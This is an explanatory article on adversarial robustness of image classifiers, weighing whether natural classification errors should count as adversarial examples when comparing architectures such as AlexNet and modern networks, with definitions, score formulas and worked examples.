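# Should an image classifier's ordinary mistakes count as adversarial when the robustness of architectures is compared?

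## Image classifiers, their ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all of them today are neural networks. Researchers measure how often such a network labels ordinary pictures correctly. They also measure its adversarial robustness, which is how often its correct answers stay correct when somebody alters the pictures slightly to cause mistakes.

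An attacker can sometimes get a mistake from a classifier without altering anything, by submitting a picture that it already gets wrong. Researchers who compare the robustness of different architectures (the number, kind and order of a network's layers) therefore have to decide whether to count such pictures as adversarial, and they have made different choices.

### Training, testing and clean accuracy

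A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through a series of layers to produce one score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. The multipliers, or weights, start out random. Engineers then run the network on a training set, a large collection of images that people have already labelled, and keep adjusting the weights so that the correct labels score higher.

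A network with millions of weights can do well on its training images but perform poorly on new ones. Researchers therefore hold back a test set of labelled images not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. The images it gets wrong are its natural errors. A network with 90% clean accuracy on 10,000 test images makes 1,000 natural errors.

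### Small changes made on purpose

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known demonstration of an attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda and shifted each pixel value up or down by .007, on the scale used by the network GoogLeNet. That is about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record, and a person can't see the difference. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon. The added pattern is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example.

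The exercise would be pointless if the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a real gibbon, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated distance. Two common distances are the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞) and the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

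*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of networks built to withstand attack, uses limits that had become customary for how much an attacker may change an image. With the numbers in an image running from 0 to 1, an attacker on small images may change every number by up to 8/255, or may make a change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. The Euclidean limit allows a shift of only about 2.3/255 per number if the change is spread evenly over 3,072 numbers, but half of the full range if only one number changes. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, the limit is 4/255 per number. All these limits are meant to keep the true label the same.

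Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes matter by using a simple classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the n numbers in the image. If an attacker moves every number by ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. The effect of a fixed ε therefore grows with the size of the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as one of 32 by 32, so with weights of the same average size, the same ε moves the score 49 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same attack to work on them.

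A gradient-based attack calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would push the network further from the correct label, then changes all the values at once in the harmful directions. Stronger versions take many small steps, recalculating the directions after each one and bringing the image back within the allowed distance from the original whenever a step exceeds it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses one such version, projected gradient descent, as its main tool.

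Even the one-step attack can greatly raise a classifier's error rate. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits. Networks of this kind misread 0.94% of unaltered digits, but with ε = .25 the attacked network misread 89.4% of the altered ones.

A successful attack shows that the network can be fooled on that image, but a failed attack proves nothing, because a better one might have found a change that works. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran several attacks on 18 ImageNet networks, each time trying to force a randomly chosen wrong label. The one-step attack succeeded on fewer than 3% of images at every setting, which on its own would have made the networks look very robust. Two slower attacks succeeded almost every time on almost all of the same networks.

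Researchers cannot check every allowed change for networks of any useful size, so they cannot compute robustness exactly. Croce and colleagues instead run four different attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The result is an upper bound, so the true robustness may be lower but cannot be higher. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended about equally well, but a worse perturbation could still have existed somewhere between those points. Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound, but it is often far below the network's real robustness.

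### Four datasets

Four datasets come up again and again in this literature.

| Dataset | What the images show | Size in pixels | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | digits from house numbers, colour | 32 × 32 | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, colour | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
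| ImageNet (competition version) | photographs of all sorts of objects and animals | varies | 1,000 | about 1.2 million | 50,000 |

On MNIST, counting natural errors as adversarial is unlikely to change any sensible ranking of networks. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists test error rates from 12% for a plain linear classifier down to 0.23% (23 of 10,000 digits) for a committee of 35 networks in 2012. Later committees misread only nine. The most resistant MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained misread 17.9% of digits under the one-step attack but only about 0.8% of unaltered ones. Even if every natural error counts as a success for the attacker, natural errors make up fewer than one in twenty of that network's failures.

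SVHN looks like a similar task but was much harder, because its digits come from Google Street View photographs, with blur, odd fonts, bad light and parts of neighbouring digits. Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, where their best method got 90.6% of the test digits right. They estimated human accuracy at 98.0% by having a few of their own team read digits. Convolutional networks have since passed that figure, but for some years a respectable SVHN classifier got several digits in every hundred wrong without any attack.

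Ordinary networks have also nearly solved CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives early baseline errors of 18%, or 11% when the training set included altered copies of its images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports that CIFAR-10 classifiers now misclassify very few correctly labelled images.

Robustness rankings, however, compare networks built to resist attack. The top three on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in 2021 had clean accuracies of 92.2%, 91.1% and 88.5%. Each classified roughly 65% of the test images correctly both with and without an attack. Ordinary mistakes made up between 23% and 32% of all their failures, which is easily enough to matter when two networks have similar scores.

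ImageNet is the largest of the four and the one where natural errors have been hardest to reduce. The full collection holds over 15 million labelled photographs from the web in roughly 22,000 categories, and an annual competition used a subset covering 1,000 categories. The organisers withheld most of the competition's test labels, so researchers usually use its 50,000 validation images as the test set. In Su and colleagues' table of networks, accuracy ranges from 41.5% for a tiny mobile-phone network to 82.7% for a 2017 design, and a 2012 design reaches 56.9%.

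Progress since then has been slower. *ViT-5* (2026) describes a new network that reaches 86.0% accuracy after training on ImageNet alone, so it still misclassifies about one image in seven. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) measured 91.3% for EVA-02, the best of the ten models they tested, and 72.5% for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. Both figures leave out images that contain nothing from the 1,000 classes.

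Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to recheck all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Guo used the new labels to examine the 1,892 images that 66 different networks all got wrong according to the original labels. Of the 1,833 with a clear verdict, 61% had been mislabelled. The problem is far smaller on CIFAR-10, where the label differs from the most common human answer on 0.8% of test images. A natural error on ImageNet may therefore be either a network's mistake or a labelling mistake, and a plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them.

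### AlexNet as a yardstick

The 2012 design at 56.9% is AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto and described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional. Each slides a set of small filters across its input, so it responds to the same edge or patch of colour wherever that feature appears. The last three are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The network has about 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards.

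AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a margin that surprised the field. Top-5 error is the share of images whose true label is not among the network's five highest-scoring guesses. The winning entry averaged seven networks; a single one had an error of 18.2%. The 56.9% is top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, and it comes from a later copy of AlexNet in the software library Caffe.

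Computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two of AlexNet, according to its creators. AlexNet thus became the obvious baseline for measuring what later designs had gained or lost. It is also simple, well known in the field, and free to download in trained form. Su and colleagues compared it with 17 other networks in 2018 to test whether rising accuracy had reduced robustness. *MAPS* (2026), which introduces a synthetic dataset for probing vision models, still includes it among 20 networks, with an accuracy of 56.5%, alongside modern ones at 80% to 84%. For small images such as those in CIFAR-10, researchers often build an AlexNet-style baseline, a reduced version with a few convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. It too is usually less accurate than later designs.

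This makes AlexNet an awkward baseline for robustness in particular. Without any attack, it misclassifies 43 of every 100 ImageNet images, while ConvNeXt-Base, one of the modern networks in *MAPS*, misclassifies 16. If those errors count as failures of robustness, the two networks would tie only if an attack caused 27 more new errors per 100 images in ConvNeXt-Base than in AlexNet. If only the errors caused by an attack count, AlexNet could rank as the more robust network despite getting nearly half the images wrong without one.

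Counting ordinary mistakes can affect a comparison of two architectures even when the gap is smaller. If a network misclassifies one image in ten before any attack, researchers have to decide whether those errors are failures of robustness and whether to include them in the comparison.

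## How definitions and scores treat an input that is already misclassified

Papers seldom discuss openly whether an input that is already misclassified counts as adversarial. The answer usually depends on how a paper defines an adversarial example and which images it includes in the final score. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) observed in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that authors often leave the definition implicit, even though several are in use.

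### Three definitions of an adversarial example

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the existing definitions by what the classifier's answer on the altered image must differ from. Let h be the classifier, c the true label, x the original image and x′ a version of it within the perturbation budget.

| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | The same condition when x′ = x |
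|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | h(x) ≠ h(x), never true |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | h(x) ≠ c(x), true for every natural error |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | h(x) ≠ c(x), true for every natural error |

If an attacker submits an unaltered photograph of a cat that the classifier already labels "dog", it is not an adversarial example under prediction change, because the classifier's answer has not changed. It is one under corrupted instance and error region, because the answer differs from the true label, "cat". Diochnos and colleagues also calculated the adversarial risk of some simple classifiers, which is the probability that a random input has an adversarial example within the budget. When the budget is zero, this risk is zero under prediction change and equals the ordinary error rate under the other two definitions.

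Once the attacker may alter the cat picture, prediction change counts a small alteration that moves the answer from "dog" to "cat" as a successful attack, even though the classifier is now right. If the answer stays "dog" whatever the attacker does, the picture counts as robust. Wang and colleagues noted that a network which always gives the same wrong answer would pass a test of this kind. Prediction change therefore keeps natural errors in the score and measures how hard the wrong answers are to change.

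The definitions coincide when two conditions hold. If the classifier is right about the original, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If no allowed change alters the true label, then c(x) = c(x′), and corrupted instance and error region are the same test. Diochnos and colleagues call this second condition "truth proximity". Image researchers try to meet it by allowing only small changes. They largely have to rely on it, because nobody has labelled the altered images and the error-region condition can't be checked directly. Croce and colleagues, for instance, compare the classifier's answer on an altered image with the label of the original.

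If truth proximity holds, the definitions disagree only about natural errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, call the three definitions nearly equivalent in practice, arguing that real classifiers are highly accurate and the changes are small. The first assumption is reasonable for a digit classifier with 99% clean accuracy, but not for AlexNet on ImageNet, which is much less accurate.

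Diochnos and colleagues studied classifiers whose inputs are strings of random bits. The true labels and the classifier's labels each follow a rule that gives "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists two bits, and the classifier's rule lists those two and 18 irrelevant ones. The classifier then almost always outputs "no" and is wrong on about a quarter of inputs. For a classifier this inaccurate, the definitions can give very different averages for the number of bits an attacker must flip.

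- Under prediction change, 10. The formula of Diochnos and colleagues is half the length of the classifier's list, plus a term that is negligible here.
- Under corrupted instance, about 7.75, because the quarter of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong need no flips.
- Under error region, about 1. The attacker only has to set the two important bits to 1, after which the right answer is yes and the classifier still says no.

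The classifier is very robust by the first measure, but only because it almost never labels an input positive. The error-region figure is so low partly because the attacker may change the input's correct label, which truth proximity would forbid. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the general default, since only that definition guarantees that the classifier misclassifies the input it receives.

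### Keeping ordinary error in a separate term

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a narrower definition, under which a natural error is never adversarial. They judge a classifier f against a reference classifier g, which for pictures is human vision. A change δ is adversarial only if its size is at most ε and

- f(x) = g(x): the classifier agreed with the reference on the original;
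- g(x + δ) = g(x): the reference gives the same answer after the change;
- f(x + δ) ≠ g(x): the classifier no longer agrees.

When f is wrong about the original, there is no agreement to break, and Suggala and colleagues treat the mistake as standard classification error. Their adversarial risk follows from this. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

R_adv(f) = the average over inputs of max [ ℓ(f(x + δ), g(x)) − ℓ(f(x), g(x)) ],

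where the maximum runs over changes that are small enough and leave the reference's answer alone. An image that the classifier got right and an attack can spoil contributes 1 − 0 = 1. A natural error contributes 1 − 1 = 0.

Natural errors still count, because Suggala and colleagues train classifiers to minimise R(f) + λR_adv(f), where R(f) is the ordinary error, R_adv(f) is the attack-induced error, and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. At λ = 1 the two kinds of error count equally, and the sum is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong either before or after an attack. That share is 100% minus robust accuracy as long as truth proximity holds, so robust accuracy can be read as the special case of equal weights.

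The ordinary-error term is necessary because a classifier that is wrong about every image has an adversarial risk of zero, since it has no correct predictions for an attack to change.

Suggala and colleagues wrote the definition to address a different dispute, over earlier papers' conclusion that no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. They replied that those papers penalised a classifier for changing its answer even where the true label had changed too. Under their definition, the conflict disappears in principle. If the reference g is the most accurate classifier that the data allow, a classifier identical to g has the lowest possible ordinary error and zero adversarial risk, so it minimises the sum at any λ.

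### Formulas for the scores

Most published comparisons report a single score rather than a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier gets n of a test set's N images right without an attack, so its clean accuracy is n/N. For each image, let d be the minimum adversarial distance, which is 0 for a natural error and otherwise the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. All the common scores count or average these distances.

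| What the score measures | Natural errors counted, with d = 0 | Natural errors left out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images still correct at budget ε | robust accuracy = (number with d > ε) / N | 1 − attack success rate = (number with d > ε) / n |
| Share of images wrong at budget ε | 1 − robust accuracy = (number with d ≤ ε) / N | attack success rate = (number with 0 < d ≤ ε) / n |
| Typical distance | median of all N distances | median of the n distances above zero |

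In the row for images still correct, both formulas have the same numerator and differ only in the denominator. Multiplying (number with d > ε) / n by n/N gives (number with d > ε) / N, so

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state this identity and report the values on both sides of it. They compute the attack success rate only on initially correct images, to separate the effect of the attack from errors the classifier already made. Some papers instead divide the number of successful attacks by all N images, and the identity then fails. This rate equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which is the adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues.

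The identity also implies that two networks with equal clean accuracy rank in the same order on robust accuracy and on attack success rate. The two rankings differ only when the network with the lower attack success rate also has lower clean accuracy, and that disadvantage outweighs its advantage under attack.

### A worked example with ten images

Suppose the minimum distances for two networks on ten test images are:

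- network A: 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6
- network B: 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4

Network A misclassifies four images without an attack, and network B misclassifies one. With a budget of ε = 2.5, an attacker can make A misclassify one of the six images it gets right, the one at distance 2, and make B misclassify two of its nine, those at distances 1 and 2.

| Score | Natural errors | Network A | Network B | More robust |
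|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | counted | 50% | 70% | B |
| Median distance | counted as zero | 2.5 | 3 | B |
| Mean distance | counted as zero | 2.4 | 2.7 | B |
| Attack success rate | left out | 16.7% | 22.2% | A |
| Median distance | left out | 4 | 3 | A |
| Mean distance | left out | 4 | 3 | A |

B scores higher than A on every measure that counts natural errors and lower on every measure that leaves them out. The identity holds for both networks: 60% × 5/6 = 50% for A, and 90% × 7/9 = 70% for B. A similar rule applies to means, because adding zeros to a list reduces its mean in proportion: 60% × 4 = 2.4 for A, and 90% × 3 = 2.7 for B. B's clean accuracy is 1.5 times A's, while A's correct answers survive attack only 1.07 times as often as B's, so B has the higher product. Real networks can change order in the same way, as the top three on the 2021 leaderboard of Croce and colleagues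 do, though by less than one percentage point.

A has an ordinary error of 0.4 and an adversarial risk of 0.1, while B has 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. Their weighted sums, 0.4 + 0.1λ and 0.1 + 0.2λ, are equal at λ = 3, and A's is lower only when λ is above 3. Anyone who prefers A at this budget therefore treats one error caused by an attack as worse than three ordinary errors.

B's lead on robust accuracy also depends on the budget. When natural errors count, the more accurate network starts ahead, but a large enough budget can erase its lead. At ε = 3.5, A has four images right (40%) and B has three (30%), so A scores higher even with its natural errors counted against it. On attack success rate, A does at least as well as B at every budget.

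### Medians and areas in published work

Several research groups avoid choosing a budget by reporting distances. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) uses the median distance, counting images the network already gets wrong as zero and images on which every attack failed as infinity. The median is then the size of change at which the network's accuracy falls to 50%. A mean would be useless here, because a single infinite entry would make it infinite.

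Their results show why they distrusted fixed budgets. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88% accuracy and a new network called Binary ABS kept 77%. But the median perturbation needed to fool the network was larger for Binary ABS, at 0.44 compared with 0.34. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network for a limit of 0.3, and a slightly larger limit, such as 0.35, would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. Both networks had clean accuracy of about 99%, so natural errors did not cause the disagreement between the two measures.

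The zeros strongly affect a less accurate network's median. If clean accuracy is below 50%, more than half the entries are zero, so the median is zero however well the network's correct answers resist attack. If accuracy is just above 50%, the median depends on the few correct answers that are easiest to spoil. AlexNet's zeros fill the lowest 43% of the list, so its median falls about 12% of the way up the distances for the images it classifies correctly. For a modern network with 84% clean accuracy, the median falls about 40% of the way up. Comparing the two medians would therefore match some of AlexNet's weakest correct answers with fairly typical ones from the modern network.

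The same rule for zeros and infinities appears as a formal definition in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which compares classifiers that match inputs to stored prototypes. A list of distances is also convenient because counting how many exceed each ε gives the robust accuracy at that budget. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that an attack that looks for the smallest successful change therefore covers every budget in one run.

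Plotting those counts gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls as the attacker's budget grows. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) summarise the curve by the area under it, which they call the accuracy-robustness area. They include only the part above the accuracy of a naive classifier, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The whole area under the curve would equal the mean distance with already misclassified inputs counted as zero.

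Woods and colleagues test random images until they have 1,000 that the network classifies correctly, and find a minimum distance for each. They then add a zero for every image the network misclassified along the way. For a network with 70% clean accuracy, the resulting list has about 1,429 entries, 1,000 of them above zero.

This method counts natural errors in full, but a much less accurate network can still score higher. On CIFAR-10, Woods and colleagues compared their own network, with 68.4% clean accuracy, to one from Mądry's group with 90.9%. They measured distance as the Euclidean length of the change divided by the square root of the number of values in the image, so that 1 is the difference between an all-black and an all-white picture. The Mądry network was no better than guessing once changes reached about 0.03, while theirs stayed above chance until about 0.07. The area under the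 curve was 0.0124 for the Mądry network and 0.0197 for theirs. However, the Mądry network was more accurate for changes smaller than about 0.013, which Woods and colleagues say a person would generally not notice. An area that extends to much larger changes gives a lot of weight to attacks that may be visible.

### Defaults in attack software

Many researchers run attacks from a ready-made library, so the library's default can determine whether natural errors count as adversarial. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), which describes one of the best-known libraries, defines a network's robustness as the average minimum adversarial perturbation over many images. The definition leaves the treatment of natural errors open, but according to Foolbox's *FAQ*, the library does not attack an input that the network already misclassifies. It returns the unaltered input as an adversarial example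 at distance 0, and it records a failed attack as infinity. Schott and colleagues, who used Foolbox for their attacks, follow the same convention in a paper that Rauber, Brendel and Bethge co-wrote.

The sample code on the package's download page, PyPI's *Python toolbox to create adversarial examples that fool neural networks*, takes the median over a list that includes these zeros. It also prints how many inputs the network misclassified without any perturbation, so a user who wants the median without the zeros can tell how many to drop. In Foolbox 3.0.2, some random-noise attacks have a setting, on by default, that checks whether the original input is already adversarial.

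A paper can exclude natural errors from its definition of adversarial examples and still count them as failures in its robustness score. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) write that an adversarial example is meaningful only if the network classified the unaltered image correctly, and they attack only images that the network gets right. They define robust accuracy as a share of all the images in the dataset, so every natural error counts as a failure. The definition and the score are consistent, because natural errors lower the score without being called adversarial. But a reader who saw only the definition could easily expect the score to exclude them.

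A score's name also doesn't reliably show how it treats images that were already misclassified. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for the share of all images that are still correct after an attack. Holistic AI's software library uses the same name for the share of initially correct images that remain correct. In the worked example, network A's adversarial accuracy would be 50% under the first formula and 83.3% under the second, and network B's would be 70% and 77.8%. A paper that used one formula for A and the other for B could rank either network higher.

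*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) defines the aim of an untargeted attack, which accepts any new answer, as a change in the classifier's prediction: C(x + ρ(x)) ≠ C(x), where C is the classifier and ρ(x) is the change to the input x. The toolbox's function for average minimum perturbation, listed in *art.metrics*, takes a classifier, a set of images and an attack. It does not take true labels, so it cannot distinguish a natural error from a correct answer.

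Under prediction change, a natural error has a distance above zero, equal to the size of the change needed to alter its wrong label. Suppose that every natural error in the ten-image example keeps its wrong label up to a distance of 6. Network A's mean distance is then 4.8 and network B's is 3.3, compared with 4 and 3 when natural errors are left out. A's lead grows because it has more wrong labels and they are hard to change. Removing the natural errors before running the attack avoids this.

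## The case for counting natural errors: an attacker can use them as they are

The argument for counting natural errors is that an attacker wants a wrong answer from the classifier and can get one without altering a picture. Classifiers misclassify some unaltered pictures from datasets such as SVHN and CIFAR-10, and an attacker can simply submit one of those. A score that leaves them out, such as attack success rate, therefore understates what the attacker can do.

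This holds only if the attacker can pick which picture to submit, or can keep trying until one works.

### The test set attack

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, as part of a wider complaint that research on small perturbations had become disconnected from real security problems. They define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. This is broader than definitions based on perturbations, because the attacker must supply the input but need not make it by altering an original picture.

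Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, coined the term "adversarial example" and had used the same definition in a lecture that year. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes a phone photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading vision model gave it a single tag, "material". His family weren't sure what it was either, though apple was their top guess. He counts the unaltered photograph as adversarial because he had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. On this reading, a natural error is adversarial only when somebody picks the image to fool the model, rather than when the image arrives by chance.

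The test set attack is the simplest attack that fits the definition. The attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues use it as a check on proposed defences, and every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it because every one had some test error. They also cite eleven papers whose defences raised the test error, and point out that these networks are more vulnerable to the attack than undefended ones. The third network on the 2021 RobustBench leaderboard, for example, gets 11.5% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong, almost six times as many as an ordinary network with 98% clean accuracy would.

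This follows from the definition of the attack, but Gilmer and colleagues go further and write that higher test error "should be assumed" to make a system less secure. They reason that defenders seldom know an attacker's aims and limits, and that a classifier that is wrong on more of the possible inputs should intuitively be easier to attack. They did not test this experimentally.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors in a separate subsection of the same paper. He thought the volume of errors rarely matters for security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and also fool other networks. For example, the altered images that the one-step gradient attack produces occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, yet an attacker can find them immediately and they fool most undefended networks. A network with fewer natural errors could therefore still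 be the easier target. Goodfellow would decide how much clean accuracy to give up by estimating how often the network will face an attacker in use.

A more recent criticism of mathematical guarantees supports Gilmer and colleagues. A certified defence proves that no change within a given distance will alter the network's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that such a proof can hold for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Academic papers usually avoid this problem by checking the answers against known labels, but a system in use has no such labels, so its owner could receive a wrong answer to an unaltered picture along with a guarantee that the answer is stable.

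### When the attacker can choose the picture

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit, and give examples of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Chooses the starting input? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody could notice | no | none found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | no | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
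| Anything that looks like a real input | yes | getting a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything that carries the required content | yes | email spam, malware |
| Anything at all | yes | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Natural errors are most useful to the attackers in the last three rows, who can look for one and submit it. The pirate with a boxing match, however, can't switch to another broadcast that the filter misses, so natural errors help such an attacker only by luck, at the rate they occur. Robust accuracy fits this situation well, since it scores the network on a random sample of starting pictures and counts each natural error once.

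The "Not Hotdog" app shows how little skill a test set attack requires. The app reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog and is reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for the hashtag #NotHotDog and found many pictors that had fooled it, taken by people with no apparent expertise in machine learning. Some users had staged the scene, such as by putting a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Others had just photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone, which Gilmer and colleagues regard as test set attacks. These examples can't show how often the app fails, because people post the funny failures and nobody counted the attempts that didn't fool it.

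Stop signs are a less convincing example of an attacker who can choose the input freely. Papers on perturbations often describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that sign detectors are imperfect, so cars will misread some unaltered signs. An attacker willing to cause a crash at any junction could look for one of those signs. But an attacker who wants a crash at a particular junction is limited to the sign there, and could cover it with a bag or knock it down more easily than design a subtle pattern.

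Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone should want a stop sign classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary signs more often. Their argument is as much about safety as security, since a car that misses a stop sign is dangerous whether or not an attacker is involved.

An attacker who can alter pictures as well as choose them may not need natural errors, which are slow to find when a classifier is accurate. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues misreads about 1% of unaltered digits, so an attacker submitting random digits would need 69 tries for an even chance of one mistake. When Gilmer and colleagues instead drew a line across each digit at a random angle, the median number of tries needed to cause a mistake was six. The digits stayed readable, and the attack required no knowledge of the network.

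### How many tries the attack takes

A year later, Goodfellow (2019) worked out the consequences of the test set attack in *A Research Agenda*, starting with the assumptions behind clean accuracy. Clean accuracy predicts future performance only if future inputs come from the same source as the test images and arrive independently of one another. Researchers who study perturbations drop the assumption about the source, since attacked images differ from natural ones, but they still draw the starting images independently. A real attacker can search for one misclassified image and then send it repeatedly.

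Let r be the share of natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who submits random inputs needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. If the attacker has m tries in total and spends the rest repeating that mistake, the error rate under attack is about

(m − 1/r) / m.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has 98% clean accuracy (r = 0.02) and an attacker may submit 10,000 images, the size of the test set. The attacker needs 50 tries on average to find the first mistake, and can then submit the same unaltered image for the remaining 9,950. The network then gets 9,951 of the 10,000 submissions wrong, or 99.51%.

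Lowering r only delays this, because for any r above zero the error rate under attack approaches 100% as m grows. Goodfellow calculates that holding it to 5% over 10,000 tries would require an r of roughly 0.0001, or one natural error in 10,000 images. He suspects that on many tasks no classifier could do so well, because some inputs are too ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, 0.8% of test images have disputed labels, which is 80 times that rate.

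Even r = 0.0001 protects the defender less than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that the first mistake always comes on the average try. This matters little when 1/r is much smaller than m, but when the two are similar, an attacker who finds a mistake early has thousands of tries left to repeat it. Averaged over when the first mistake occurs, the error rate is about 1 − (1 − e^(−rm)) / (rm). That gives 37% at r = 0.0001, and r must be about 0.00001 to keep the error rate to 5%.

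Wrong labels have the opposite effect. If the network classifies a picture correctly but the dataset has mislabelled it, the picture counts as an error that an attacker can't use, so on ImageNet finding a first real mistake might take noticeably more than 1/r tries.

The attack also takes longer when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. Goodfellow's rough rule is to divide the error rate r by the number of classes, so the CIFAR-10 network takes 500 tries instead of 50. An ImageNet network with 86% clean accuracy takes about 7,100, well under the 50,000 images in the validation set. Real mistakes are not spread evenly over the classes, so some wrong answers will be much easier to get than others. Goodfellow thinks the attack is no longer very effective in speech recognition, where the output can be any sentence.

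His complaint about averages has reappeared in recent work on perturbations. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that users can learn nothing from a high robust accuracy about the inputs that are easiest to attack. They gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images that were probably near a boundary between two classes, and trained a network to resist attack. On the images whose wrong labels the network had learned, small changes restored the correct label 91.1% of the time. The ordinary attack success rate was 36.8%. Both figures still depend on perturbations, and the gap between them mostly reflects the choice of starting image, since Jung and Szyller picked these images for being fragile.

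### What repetition does to a comparison of two networks

Suppose two networks misclassify 9.6% and 1.3% of unmodified images. An attacker who tries such images at random needs about 10 tries on average to find a mistake on the first network and 77 on the second. If the attacker then resubmits that misclassified image for the rest of 10,000 tries, the error rates rise to about 99.9% and 99.2%. The first network makes more than seven times as many ordinary mistakes, but under this attack the error rates differ by less than one percentage point.

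Unlimited repetition is therefore a reason to trust neither network, and a poor reason for ranking the more accurate one higher. The difference in accuracy matters again if the attacker has only a few tries, since the chance of at least one mistake in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − r)^K, where r is the chance of a mistake on a single try.

| Tries allowed | Chance of a mistake, 90.4% clean accuracy | Chance of a mistake, 98.7% clean accuracy |
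|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 39.6% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 12.3% |
| 50 | 99.4% | 48.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The more accurate network is much safer at ten tries and somewhat safer at a hundred. By a thousand tries the advantage has gone.

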